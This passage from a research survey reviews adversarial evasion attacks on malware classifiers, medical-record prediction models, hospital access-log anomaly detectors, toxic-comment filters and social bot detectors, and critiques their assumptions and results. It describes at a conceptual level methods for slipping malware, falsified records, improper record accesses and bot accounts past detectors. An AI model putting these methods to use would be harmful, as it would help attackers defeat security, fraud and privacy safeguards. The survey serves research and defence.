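The attack copies pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one. The copied code never runs, so it should not affect what the app does, but the classifier still counts its features. The researchers measured the features of each piece beforehand, including side effects, and discarded any piece that looked malicious overall. To keep the apps plausible, they also rejected pieces that needed more than one new permission or any permission that Android lists as dangerous.

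The attack ran in two settings. The low-confidence attack stopped as soon as the classifier labelled the app harmless. The high-confidence attack continued until the app's score was well within the usual range for harmless apps.

| Classifier and setting | Malicious apps attacked | Attempts completed without a software error | Completed apps that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
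| DREBIN, high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes attempts in which the software that altered the apps failed. If these count as unsuccessful attacks, the rate is between 73% and 90%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool and see no obstacle in principle. This is plausible, but failures were more common in the settings that required more additions, so an attacker with the same tool would have found Sec-SVM somewhat harder to evade.

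Evading Sec-SVM took more added features than evading DREBIN, over 50 on average, but one piece of code can add many features, so a higher count does not necessarily mean much more effort. On the measures the researchers compared, apps altered to evade Sec-SVM differed little from those altered to evade DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Counting changed features had therefore overstated Sec-SVM's robustness.

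Altering an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that "adversarial malware as a service" was a realistic threat. The method is fast enough to use on thousands of apps, but the attacker in these tests had the classifier's weights and training data, which a commercial vendor would normally keep secret.

The evidence that the apps still worked is weaker. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a simulated phone. This test would reveal a badly damaged app, but not one whose malicious function had stopped working. They argued that the attack's design preserved this function, because the added code never runs and so cannot interfere with the rest. They also argued that the altered apps were plausible because the added code came from real apps, but did not report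 asking analysts to inspect them.

### How many attacks came with a working app

Most researchers had not done even a brief check on an emulator. Berger, Dvir and Hajaj (2022), in *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*, compared 32 attacks published between 2012 and 2022. At least 20 were published without any test of whether the altered apps still worked. For three others, including the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, the tests consisted only of installing and starting the apps. For at least eight, the tests also included running commands in the apps.

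These numbers are worse than they appear, because the survey was meant to cover only attacks on actual apps, not those that alter feature vectors. It applied this limit loosely, including the attack by Grosse and colleagues, who worked with lists of features. Attacks that began with a mathematical method were particularly likely to go untested. According to Berger and colleagues, the designers of these attacks commonly assumed that their changes were harmless, often because they had only added code.

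Berger and colleagues recommend that researchers use software to click and tap through an altered app, and that they agree on a standard way to do this. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how many apps to test. The tools are also hard to keep working, and one that they tried, CuckooDroid, no longer functioned.

Attacks still seem to work when the altered apps are tested more thoroughly. The survey reports a complete loss of detection for several attacks whose designers ran commands in the altered apps, including a 2022 attack by Berger and others on MaMaDroid. EvadeDroid, also from 2022, treats the classifier as a black box and checks that the altered apps install and start. The survey reports that it reduced detection by 81%. These attacks had different targets and used different apps, so the figures cannot show how much keeping an app functional reduces an attack's success.

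Berger and colleagues also cite their own study, which found that attacks on feature values poorly predict the results of attacks on real Android apps. A success rate may be too high because some of the altered feature vectors match no working app, or too low because the researchers limited the number of features an attacker could change.

Several members of the original group returned to the problem in Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*. Using 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, they again found that an attacker could evade both an advanced classifier and its hardened version, taking a few minutes per app on average. They also tested whether training on attacked apps would help.

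In this version, "absent artifacts" replaces robustness to preprocessing as the fourth constraint. The new name puts more emphasis on the traces an attack leaves, which may let an analyst recognise an altered app even if no cleaning step would restore the original.

### Patient records and social media accounts

Pierazzi and colleagues used their constraints to compare attacks on images, audio, text and several kinds of program, but not on patient records or social media accounts. The last two columns of this table extend the comparison to those two areas and are this report's interpretation.

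| Constraint | Android app | Patient record | Social media account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Add code | Add or omit codes and notes; change a stored measurement, given write access | Change the profile and posts; follow people; open more accounts |
| Preserved semantics | The malicious functions still work | In billing fraud, the claim still earns the higher payment | The account still gets its message to its audience |
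| Plausibility | An analyst takes it for an ordinary app | Diagnoses, drugs and test results fit together | Users and moderators take it for a person's account |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives removal of unused code | The change survives error checks and the replacement of extreme values | The change survives the removal of spam posts and fake followers |

The concept of side-effect features also applies well to health records and social networks. A false diabetes code looks odd in a record with no glucose test and no diabetes drug, so a careful attacker would have to add both, and each extra entry may move the model's prediction away from the attacker's goal. A bot that follows many real people to look sociable also changes its ratio of followers to accounts followed, which a detector may use as a sign of automation.

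The analogy is weaker for social networks because an account's features depend on other accounts. If G is the whole network and v is the account, the feature mapping is φ(v, G), and the attacker has to transform G. Other users also add and remove links, so the account's features may change again before the detector runs. Some transformations, such as gaining a real follower, succeed only with a certain probability.

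A bot's semantics can also be partly preserved. A bot that loses a tenth of its audience still works, but less well, whereas an app's malicious function either passes a test or fails it. The bot's operator might accept a smaller audience to avoid detection, like the spammers in the model by Dalvi and colleagues.

For patient records, the formal condition for preprocessing is too strict. It requires cleaning to leave the altered record exactly as it was, but software that fills in missing measurements changes most records, including those that nobody has tampered with. A more useful condition is that the model still gives the wrong output after cleaning, or

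F(φ(A(T(z)))) < 0.

This would rule out an attack that depends on one extreme reading if the software replaces that reading with the previous value, as Sun and colleagues did in preparing their data. It would allow an attack that depends on a diagnosis code, even if the software fills in a missing temperature in the same record.

A deeper difference between programs and health records is that only programs can be tested on their own. An app is malicious because of what it does, so an analyst can run the altered version to see whether it is still malicious. A record only describes a patient, so someone has to examine the patient or find independent evidence to establish whether the patient has diabetes. The correct label may also change after the attack, because a doctor who trusts a false entry may give a treatment that alters the patient's condition.

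## 2020 to 2024: altering medical codes and hospital access logs

After 2019, researchers who attacked medical codes first studied how to find which codes to change, and only later whether a doctor would believe the altered record. The search is hard because the effect of changing one code depends on the other codes in the record. A code for high blood pressure may barely affect a heart-failure prediction in one record but flip it in another that also contains a code for kidney disease. With a linear classifier, an attacker can measure the effect of each change separately and add them up, but this doesn't work with a neural network.

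The longest records in the heart-failure data that Bao and colleagues used have 200 visits, with 4,130 possible codes at each, so there are 826,000 possible single changes. A computer can try these one by one, but there are about 9 × 10^16 possible sets of three changes, which is too many to try.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

The usual shortcut is greedy search, in which the attacker makes the single change that helps most, then finds the best second change given the first, and so on. For three changes, this takes about 2.5 million tests, compared with 9 × 10^16 to test every combination. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, asked how close the changes found this way come to the best possible set.

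Let g(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by making some or all of the changes in a set S. If g is submodular, meaning that each change adds less when the attacker has already made others, greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

Neural networks often break this rule, because two codes can have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Wang, Han and colleagues therefore used a looser condition, weak submodularity, which measures how badly a function breaks the rule. For a set A of extra changes, they compare

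(sum of the gains from making each change in A alone) / (gain from making all of A together).

The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value of this ratio over all starting points and sets A within the budget. If γ is 1 or more, the function is submodular. If γ is lower, greedy search still reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score.

Suppose two codes each raise the score by 0.02 alone but by 0.50 together. Then γ is at most 0.04/0.50 = 0.08, and the guarantee falls below 8%. Greedy search would choose any code that adds 0.03 on its own over either of these two.

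Even with the full guarantee, an attack can fail to change the predicted label, because the guarantee covers only the score. If the best set of changes would raise the wrong label's probability from 0 to 0.70, greedy search is guaranteed only to reach 0.44, which might not be enough to change the prediction.

Wang, Han and colleagues also proved a lower limit on γ that depends on how smoothly the model's score changes. This implies that a model with a smoother score can be easier to attack. They tested this with three versions of an LSTM that predicts heart failure, using the records of 7,314 patients and keeping 500 for the attack. The first version was ordinary. The second had only positive weights, which makes the attacker's problem submodular. In the third, they replaced strongly negative weights with random positive ones to make the score less smooth. All three were about 93% accurate.

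The attack used gradients to shortlist codes, then searched the shortlist greedily. It flipped about 98% of predictions in every version. On average it needed 1.4 to 1.6 changes against the model with positive weights, 1.8 to 2.1 against the ordinary model and about 3 against the less smooth one, as the theory suggests. With a random shortlist, it flipped at most 25% of the ordinary model's predictions within the 60-second limit.

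Given up to an hour per record, a greedy search through all the codes flipped every prediction by changing one code in each record, so the difficulty of choosing combinations of codes hardly mattered for these records.

These may not all have been errors. The attack could add or delete any code at any visit, and the researchers left for later work the problem of keeping the altered data meaningful. If the added code was for a serious heart condition, the model may have been right to change its answer, much as a network model may be right to relabel an account whose links have changed.

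They ran the same method on 29,641 computer intrusions, each a sequence of 20 steps chosen from 1,103 malicious actions. The model predicted whether the intruder's next action would be one of two especially dangerous ones. The attack again succeeded at least about 98% of the time, usually with one or two changes. Adding a code to a medical record only requires access to the record, but in practice an intruder would have to carry out a different action at the changed step, and the intrusion might then fail.

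### Treating each feature as a slot machine

This version of greedy search slows down quickly because it tests each new change with every subset of the earlier ones. There are eight subsets after three changes and 1,024 after ten. Bao and colleagues designed FEAT, a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of search rounds.

FEAT treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. In FEAT, each feature the attacker could alter is a machine. The reward for altering it depends on how far the wrong label's score then exceeds the right one's. FEAT chooses the feature with the highest value of

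average reward + √(α · variance · log t / n) + (log t)/n,

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times FEAT has tried this feature, and α controls how much it explores.

Suppose that after 12 rounds FEAT has tried one feature ten times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another twice, with an average of 0.5. If the rewards did not vary, the first feature's value is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and the second's is 0.5 + 1.24 = 1.74. FEAT therefore tries the second feature again, although its average reward is lower.

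To save time, FEAT considers only the features ranked highest by gradient, and it recomputes the ranking every few rounds. Bao and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the method loses compared with always choosing the best feature. The proof assumes the rewards are stable, but each change to a record affects the reward for the next. They acknowledge they have no proof for this case, and rely on experiments in which the rewards of the top features changed little over a few rounds.

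They tested FEAT on four kinds of data, including the heart-failure records and intrusion logs from the 2020 study. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Data | Changes allowed | FEAT | Greedy search with gradients | Greedy search without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure records | 6 | 94% (20) | 94% (35) | 84% (58,000) |
| Computer intrusions | 5 | 92% (111) | 77% (127) | 80% (37,000) |
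| Behaviour of Windows programs | 14 | 91% (5,923) | 80% (27,758) | 88% (213,256) |
| Yelp reviews | 6 | 97% (887) | 96% (7,000) | 97% (24,000) |

On health records, FEAT was faster than the other gradient-based method but no more successful. It took 0.35 seconds per record, compared with 27.5 seconds for greedy search with gradients and 482 seconds for greedy search without them. The search without gradients did worse than in the 2020 study, probably in part because Bao and colleagues stopped every attack after 1,000 seconds.

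The malware classifier was the hardest to fool, requiring a larger attack budget and far more queries. Bao and colleagues changed only the feature values given to the classifier and did not build programs whose behavior matched those values.

### MedAttacker: replacing codes without seeing the model

FEAT needs the model's gradients, whereas MedAttacker, by Ye and colleagues, needs only the model's risk scores. MedAttacker is also more restricted in its changes, because it can only replace a code with one of at most ten candidates from the same medical category.

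The attack first picks a visit and then a code within it. To estimate how much a visit matters, it compares the model's score for the patient's history up to and including that visit with the score for the history up to the visit before:

ξ = F(v₁, …, v_t) − F(v₁, …, v_{t−1}).

For each code, MedAttacker measures how much the score changes when the code is missing. It uses these changes to set the initial probabilities of choosing each visit and code. It then tries the possible replacements and keeps the one that changes the score most. Through reinforcement learning, it becomes more likely to choose visits and codes where replacements had a large effect.

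The data came from insurance claims and covered heart failure, kidney disease and dementia, with 9,540 to 12,320 patients per condition. Patients averaged about 40 visits. The attacker could see 20 of them and replace five codes. The first three columns of figures give the success rate against each model, and the last gives LAVA's rate against RETAIN.

| Condition | HiTANet | RETAIN | SAnD | Average of the three | LAVA against RETAIN |
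|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23.1% | 9.0% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| Kidney disease | 21.9% | 8.8% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 10.9% |
| Dementia | 26.8% | 14.7% | 4.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% |

LAVA, which uses the model's gradients, did better on heart failure and kidney disease. Ye and colleagues suggest that it did worse on dementia because the model had less training data, which may have made its gradients misleading. They could compare the two attacks only on RETAIN, for which LAVA's code was available.

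MedAttacker's success rates are far below FEAT's 94%, but the two are hard to compare because the data and models were different, and because Ye and colleagues divided the number of successful attacks by all the patients in the test set, including those the model had already misclassified. MedAttacker's restriction to similar codes probably still explains much of the gap, since an attacker who can add any diagnosis has many more options. Against HiTANet on heart failure, its success rate rose from 23% to about 31% when the attacker could replace 15 codes or see 40 visits.

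The more elaborate search helped only a little. Ye and colleagues adapted an attack designed for text by treating codes as words, and it succeeded on average 10.5%, 14.3% and 14.9% of the time on the three conditions. Random replacements succeeded about 1% of the time.

In one example, MedAttacker lowered a patient's heart-failure score from 0.70 to 0.33 by replacing three codes. It changed lower back pain to a neck condition, chronic airway obstruction to another lung disease, and alcohol abuse at the second visit to alcohol dependence in remission. Each new code is plausible on its own. But the record still listed alcohol abuse at the third and fourth visits, and a doctor who knew the patient would remember that the pain was in the lower back.

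### SurvAttack: codes that could belong to the same patient

Two codes from the same category may also exclude each other. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Their ICD-9 codes are siblings, meaning they share a parent heading, but they almost never occur together because the diseases have different causes. Similarly, a fracture of the neck of the femur cannot be both open and closed.

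SurvAttack can remove a code, replace it or add a new one. For replacements and additions, it takes the siblings of a code already in the record and keeps only those that often accompany it:

Pr(sibling | original code) > 0.75.

This would exclude the second type of diabetes. The rule also covers drugs, using a separate classification. But it applies only to pairs of siblings, so an added diagnosis could still conflict with a drug or another disease elsewhere in the record.

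To check the whole record, SurvAttack uses a neural network that turns a patient's history into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors for the original and altered records must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues considered this better than counting changes because some codes carry much more information than others.

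The similarity threshold can allow many changes to a record. In one case, SurvAttack made 11 changes to a record of 44 codes, and the similarity was still 0.96. The diagnosis it added most often was a heart attack, in 12.4% of attacks. A doctor would expect to see other evidence of a heart attack in the record, such as test results and treatment. The researchers trained the similarity network to predict survival, not to judge whether a record is believable, and they did not report asking doctors to inspect the altered records.

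The targets were survival models, which estimate the time until an event happens to a patient. Here the event was acute kidney injury, which about 16% of the 77,809 patients in the data had during the study. A hospital might use such a model to decide who needs attention first, so the order in which it ranks patients matters as much as the predicted times.

The C-index measures how well a model orders patients. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the earlier injury also has the earlier prediction, with ties counting as half. Suppose three patients are injured after 2, 5 and 9 months, and the model predicts 3, 8 and 7. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, so the C-index is 0.67. A patient who left the study uninjured after 4 months can be compared with the one injured at 2 months, but not with the one injured at 5. Random predictions score about 0.5, and a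 completely reversed order scores 0.

SurvAttack attacked the records of 3,549 patients, 565 of whom had the injury. The goal was to make the injured patients appear less urgent than the others and to scramble their order. The last two columns show a separate test on the injured patients alone.

| Survival model | All patients, before | All patients, after | Injured patients only, before | Injured patients only, after |
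|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

With all patients included, the attack almost reversed the order. But for CoxCC and DeepSurv, it changed the order among the injured patients much less, so most of the damage must have come from pushing the injured and uninjured patients apart. To do that, the attacker has to know who will be injured, which the method takes from the patients' real outcomes. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might learn who is urgent from a doctor's early judgement or an earlier accurate prediction. Neither would be as reliable, and altering thousands of patients' records at once would be hard to hide.

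### Hiding an improper look at a record

Hospitals usually let staff open any patient's record, because a delay could be dangerous in an emergency, and later check the access logs for people who opened records without a good reason. *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studies whether staff could fool a model that performs this check. It cites a news report that at least 50 employees of one hospital lost their jobs for looking at an actor's records.

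They used a year of logs from a major hospital with 11,591 staff, covering about 27 million accesses. They divided the logs into weeks and kept only inpatient stays, which left an average of 82,498 accesses a week. In their model, staff and hospital stays are the nodes of a network, and each access is a link. A graph neural network (GNN) scores every link using the employee's role and department, the patient's age, sex and diagnoses, and the other links.

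Hospitals rarely share examples of real misconduct, so Xu and colleagues simulated it, mainly by having staff open random records. The detector caught about 78% of the simulated accesses and wrongly flagged about 10% of legitimate ones. That would mean roughly 8,000 false alarms a week, more than a hospital could easily investigate. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more misconduct.

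The attack adds "covering accesses" that make an improper access look normal. In one example, a paediatric nurse who wants to see an elderly woman's record first opens the records of several pregnant women, which seems less odd for her job. Her access history then looks to the detector like that of a nurse who deals with adult women.

To choose the covering accesses, the attack computes the gradient of the target link's score with respect to every possible new link. It adds the link that would help most, provided the detector would not flag it, and repeats. An attack counts as successful only if the target access and all the covering accesses escape detection.

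| Covering accesses in one week | Success with full knowledge of the model and log |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 50 | 77% |

Every covering access escaped detection, because the attacker checked each one against the model before making it. The covering accesses raised the share of improper accesses that went unnoticed from 25% to 77%. Fifty extra accesses is a lot when the average employee in these data opened about 16 inpatient records a week, so a simple count might catch someone the GNN had missed. Each covering access may also be another breach of a patient's privacy.

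The same method worked even better on a security dataset of computer login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten covering logins were enough to hide every malicious login from a published detector, which missed 13% of them without an attack.

Poisoning the hospital model's training data was much less effective. Even adding 10,000 false accesses to the training week only raised the share of improper accesses that went undetected from 26% to 41%. Xu and colleagues think this is because most patients leave within days, so few of those in the training data are still there when the model checks the next week's log.

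### Whether hospital staff could do it

In the main test, the attacker knew the detector's parameters and everyone's accesses for the week. When the attacker knew only 30% of the log and made 50 covering accesses, about 70% of the target accesses escaped detection. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) report a corresponding figure of 25% for the covering accesses. If that is the share of individual covering accesses that escaped, about 37 of the 50 would raise an alarm, all pointing to the same employee. When the attacker knew 10% of the log, the full attack almost never did better than making no covering accesses.

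Eykholt and colleagues use this study as an example of attacks that assume too much. They first object that doctors and nurses would not have the model, because IT staff run the detector, and a nurse's request to see it would be suspicious. Xu and colleagues had justified the assumption by pointing to methods that reconstruct a model from its outputs, but these require many queries, which someone might notice.

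The second objection is about how much of the log an attacker could know. Thirty percent of a week's accesses is about 24,700. According to a survey that Eykholt and colleagues cite, an American physician sees about 20 patients a day, or 140 in a seven-day week. A physician attacking the detector would have to infer more than 24,000 other accesses, and the experiment assumed that all of them were correct. IT staff could get this information, but they might also be able to bypass the detector.

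The comparison slightly understates what a doctor could know, since many of the doctor's coworkers also access records during one patient's stay. Xu and colleagues allowed for this by making the attacker more likely to know about accesses close to their own work. It is still hard to see how a doctor could go from a few hundred or even a few thousand accesses to knowing about 24,700.

Xu and colleagues wrote that their findings raised no immediate concern for systems already in use, and they advised hospitals not to reveal which periods they use to train and run a detector. Their results still show that an accurate detector can fail against an attacker who knows it well.

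Their comparison with a simpler attack also supports the objection about access to the model. The simpler attack picks covering accesses by how similar the patients are, without using the detector. With 50 covering accesses, it hid 96% of the target accesses, but the detector flagged so many of the covering ones that only 9% of attacks succeeded completely. An employee would have been more likely to escape notice by opening only the target record than by using this attack.

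## 2020 to 2026: bot accounts, false news and abusive posts

Early attacks on network models mostly changed the links between accounts, but platforms can also classify accounts by their profiles, posting habits and text. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning on Social Network* (2021) describes a Twitter spam detector that used 21 features of each account and had a reported success rate of 87.6%. *My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) groups bot detectors by whether they use profile features, text or links, and reports that the link-based detectors, usually GNNs, perform best.

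An account holder has much more control over some of these inputs than others.

| Input | What the account holder controls | What the account holder cannot simply choose |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Name, description, picture | Verification and the account's age |
| Behaviour | When and how often the account posts | How other users respond |
| Text | Every word, provided the message still gets across | What other users write in reply |
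| Links | The accounts it follows | Which real people follow it |

Some false-news detectors also use the comments under an article. The publisher controls the article, but anyone with an account can usually add a comment.

### Misspelled insults and friendly words

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested a public service that scores how toxic a comment is. The New York Times planned to use it to flag abusive comments for its moderators. The researchers could see only the scores. They took nine phrases from the service's own website, with scores of 79% to 91%, and misspelled the insults or broke them up with dots or spaces. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%. A misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others.

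Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless phrases. Adding "not" to the insults, as in "you're not an idiot", left their scores between 65% and 84%. The scores evidently depended more on the insulting words than on what the sentence meant.

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, retested the same misspellings and got scores of 38% to 94%, which suggests that Google had updated the service. They then removed the spaces from the original phrases and added the word "love". This lowered every score to between 15% and 37%, below the 40% limit for comments that Perspective classed as unlikely to be toxic.

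They also attacked seven research models. The table gives F1 scores for two of them. An F1 score combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of posts it flags that are hateful. It ranges from 0, for a model that catches nothing, to 1, for a perfect model. "Retrained" means the researchers had added altered posts to the training data.

| Change to the hateful posts | Character-based model | Retrained | Word-based model | Retrained |
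|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Typos | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

A word-based model treats every string outside its vocabulary as the same unknown word, so a post without spaces becomes a single unknown word. A character-based model uses short runs of letters, many of which stay the same when the spaces are removed. The two models in the table also used different data, Wikipedia comments for the first and tweets for the second, which may explain part of the gap.

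A hateful message is still hateful when friendly words follow it, but they can mislead a classifier, as innocent words misled early spam filters.

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, report that their best method got 86.8% of hateful texts past deep-learning detectors without access to the model's parameters. They aimed to change the texts' meaning as little as possible.

### One new account to hide a bot

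A bot's operator can also leave the bot as it is and change its surroundings. Wang and colleagues tried to hide a bot by adding one new account and one link. If f is the detector and G′ is the network after the addition, the attack has two goals:

f(target bot, G′) = human and f(new account, G′) = human.

The second is necessary because the new account is also a bot, and a platform that detected it could remove both the account and its link.

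The attacker doesn't know the detector but can download the public network, so Wang and colleagues trained a substitute GNN on profiles, posts and links. A second model then generated the new account and selected whether to link it to the target bot or to one of the bot's neighbours. They trained this model to lower the "bot" score relative to the "human" score, as in a standard evasion attack.

The substitute model averages neighbours separately for each type of link, so adding one link has the most effect on a bot with few other links of that type.

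The design step produces an internal vector, which nobody can register as an account, so Wang and colleagues added a step that converts the vector into profile values, such as whole numbers of days and followers, and keeps them within limits. The new account has no followers, description or posts, and has been active for at most 100 days. It links to another account by following it, which on Twitter usually requires no consent.

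Researchers attacked four graph neural network (GNN) bot detectors on two Twitter datasets. Cresci-2015 contains 5,301 accounts. TwiBot-22 contains a million, too many for their hardware, so they used five parts of about 50,000 accounts each.

| Detector | Cresci-2015: target bots labelled human | Cresci-2015: new accounts detected | TwiBot-22: target bots labelled human | TwiBot-22: new accounts detected |
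|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.7% | 0% | 94.0% | 2.7% |
| HGT | 94.8% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 5.4% |
| Simple-HGN | 95.7% | 0% | 74.9% | 7.4% |
| R-GCN | 95.7% | 0.1% | 73.7% | 12.9% |

These rates are hard to interpret because the results do not show how many of the target bots the detectors missed before the attack. Only about 9% of the accounts in the TwiBot-22 parts are bots, so a detector that labelled every account human would be right about 91% of the time and would miss every bot.

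Two further tests suggest that the careful design did little to hide the target. In the first, the researchers gave the new account the target bot's own internal vector. The R-GCN detector then labelled 74.9% of target bots as human, slightly more than with the designed account, and the GCN detector labelled 86.0% as human. In the second, the researchers chose the link at random from the target and its neighbours, and the success rates barely changed. One possible explanation is that the detectors were already missing many of these bots.

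The design helped hide the new account itself. The detectors caught 27% to 39% of the copies but only 3% to 13% of the designed accounts, although the second range does not show the wide variation between repetitions.

The new account's profile can also be inconsistent with its links in the altered network. The profile can show that the account follows up to 5,000 others, but the network contains only one link from it. On a real platform, following thousands of accounts would create thousands of links, which could change the detector's output for the bot, the new account or other users.

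### RoBCtrl: many accounts working together

In RoBCtrl, a 2025 attack by Yang and colleagues, the attacker controlled 200 accounts: 100 simple automated bots, 50 "cyborg" accounts with fuller profiles and more connections, and 50 artificial accounts that imitate real users. The attack adds links from these accounts to make the detector mislabel as many target accounts as possible.

The attacker cannot see the detector but can see every profile, post and link in the network, as well as some of the correct labels. Yang and colleagues argue in the same paper that bot developers cannot access the entire network, so this attacker has more access than they consider realistic.

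RoBCtrl uses reinforcement learning, with a separate program, or agent, for each of the three types of account. At each step, the agents propose links from their accounts to a target. The rewards are 1 and −1, as in the attack by Dai and colleagues, but they depend on whether a substitute GCN mislabels the target. Each agent estimates the long-term value of a link as

Q = reward now + γ × (value of the best next step),

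where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a link fails at first but makes the next one succeed. If the attack ends there, its value is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. A link that leads to another failure is worth −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, so the agent learns to prefer the first.

After this training, the researchers ran six GNN detectors on the altered network. The detectors had been trained on the original data, so this was an evasion attack, although the paper also calls the altered network "poisoned". The table gives the range of accuracy across the detectors.

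| Dataset | Accounts | Original links | Links added (approx.) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 5,301 | 14,220 | 2,100 | 92–95% | 45–63% |
| MGTAB | 10,199 | 1,700,108 | 6,000 | 72–86% | 72–83% |
| TwiBot-20 | 229,580 | 227,979 | 9,100 | 73–86% | 54–84% |
| MGTAB-Large | 410,199 | 233,577 | 9,300 | 82–86% | 71–85% |

If the added links were spread evenly, each of the operator's accounts would make about 11 to 47 of them. That is feasible, though a platform might notice if an account made all of its links quickly.

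Yang and colleagues attribute the attack's weak effect on MGTAB to the dataset's many existing links, which make a few thousand more matter little. But two of the six detectors had little accuracy to lose. About 73% of the accounts in MGTAB are human, so labelling every account human would be right about 73% of the time, and these two detectors did no better than that before the attack. On MGTAB-Large, the accuracy of five of the six detectors fell from between 82% and 84% to about 73%, so that attack was more serious than a drop of 10 to 12 percentage points might suggest.

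The sixth detector, GraphSAGE, lost only about 2 points on MGTAB-Large and 1 on TwiBot-20. It uses a sample of each account's neighbours, and Yang and colleagues think the sample often left out the added links. On the much smaller Cresci-15 network, its accuracy fell from 95% to 57%.

The size of the effect is uncertain because another experiment in the same paper gave very different results. In that experiment, a faster version of the attack lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points on Cresci-15, compared with 29 to 50 in the main test, and by 5 to 34 points on MGTAB, compared with less than 7.

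Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of what a bot operator gains. The attack earns the same reward for making a bot look human, which helps the operator hide, as for making a person look like a bot. Mislabeling a person could harm an innocent user without protecting any bot.

Yang and colleagues found that the altered networks kept similar overall statistics, such as the distribution of links per account. But in Cresci-15, the largest connected group grew from 1,275 accounts to 1,778, and links between bots and real users became noticeably more common. A platform that monitored groups of accounts could look for both changes.

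RoBCtrl and the attack by Wang and colleagues were both tested on stored datasets, not on a live platform. In a stored dataset, nobody blocks a new follower, reports a suspicious account or changes the detector.

### Humanlike accounts and optimised accounts

If a language model writes a bot's posts, a detector trained on less convincing bots may classify the account as human, even if the operator never considered the detector. The account becomes an adversarial example only when the operator alters it to cause that error.

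Wang and colleagues describe a test in which Torusdağ and colleagues built their own bots instead of taking them from public datasets, and an existing detector failed to recognise them. This showed that the detector did not generalise well to new bots. More varied training data might correct this weakness, but an operator who optimises bots against a detector can do so again after each correction.

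RoBCtrl combines the two approaches. To make the 50 artificial accounts, Yang and colleagues took the features of real users, added random noise and trained a diffusion model to remove it. A diffusion model learns to reconstruct data from noisy versions. If x is a user's list of features and ε is random noise, the noisy version is

√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.81, for example, it contains 0.9 times the original features and about 0.44 times the noise. The reconstructed features resemble the user's without matching them exactly. The detector plays no part in this step, so the accounts are only humanlike. The optimisation comes later, when the agents choose the links.

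The researchers also ran the attack with only the simple bots, leaving out the artificial accounts and the cyborgs. On TwiBot-20, the simple bots lowered the accuracy of one detector, a graph attention network (GAT), from 85.5% to 59.5%, and the full set lowered it to 54.1%. Well-chosen links therefore caused most of GAT's drop, and humanlike profiles added little. The accuracy of another detector, AirGNN, fell from 72.7% to 67.5% with simple bots and to 55.3% with the full set, so the additional accounts had a much larger effect on it.

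Adding random links lowered the GAT's accuracy by less than one percentage point. This suggests that optimising the links matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the random links could go anywhere in the network while RoBCtrl aimed its links at the target accounts.

Neither study tests detectors on accounts whose posts were written by language models. The diffusion model produces lists of feature values rather than posts, and the accounts that Wang and colleagues added contain no text. A test of language-model accounts would need at least two groups, one with ordinary generated posts and one with posts chosen for their effect on the detector. Comparing how often each group escaped detection would show whether choosing the posts this way helped.

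### False news and the comments around it

Early attacks on false-news detectors changed an article's facts, wording or source, which usually requires control of the article. In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) considered an attacker who can only post comments. Some detectors use comments because readers' reactions help reveal false stories, but this also lets strangers influence the result. The attacker may want a false story to pass as real, or a real story to look false so that a platform removes it.

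Comments with odd spelling or random words would be easy to filter out. MALCOM therefore trains a text generator on four goals at once, by minimising the sum

L(imitation) + L(style) + L(topic) + L(label).

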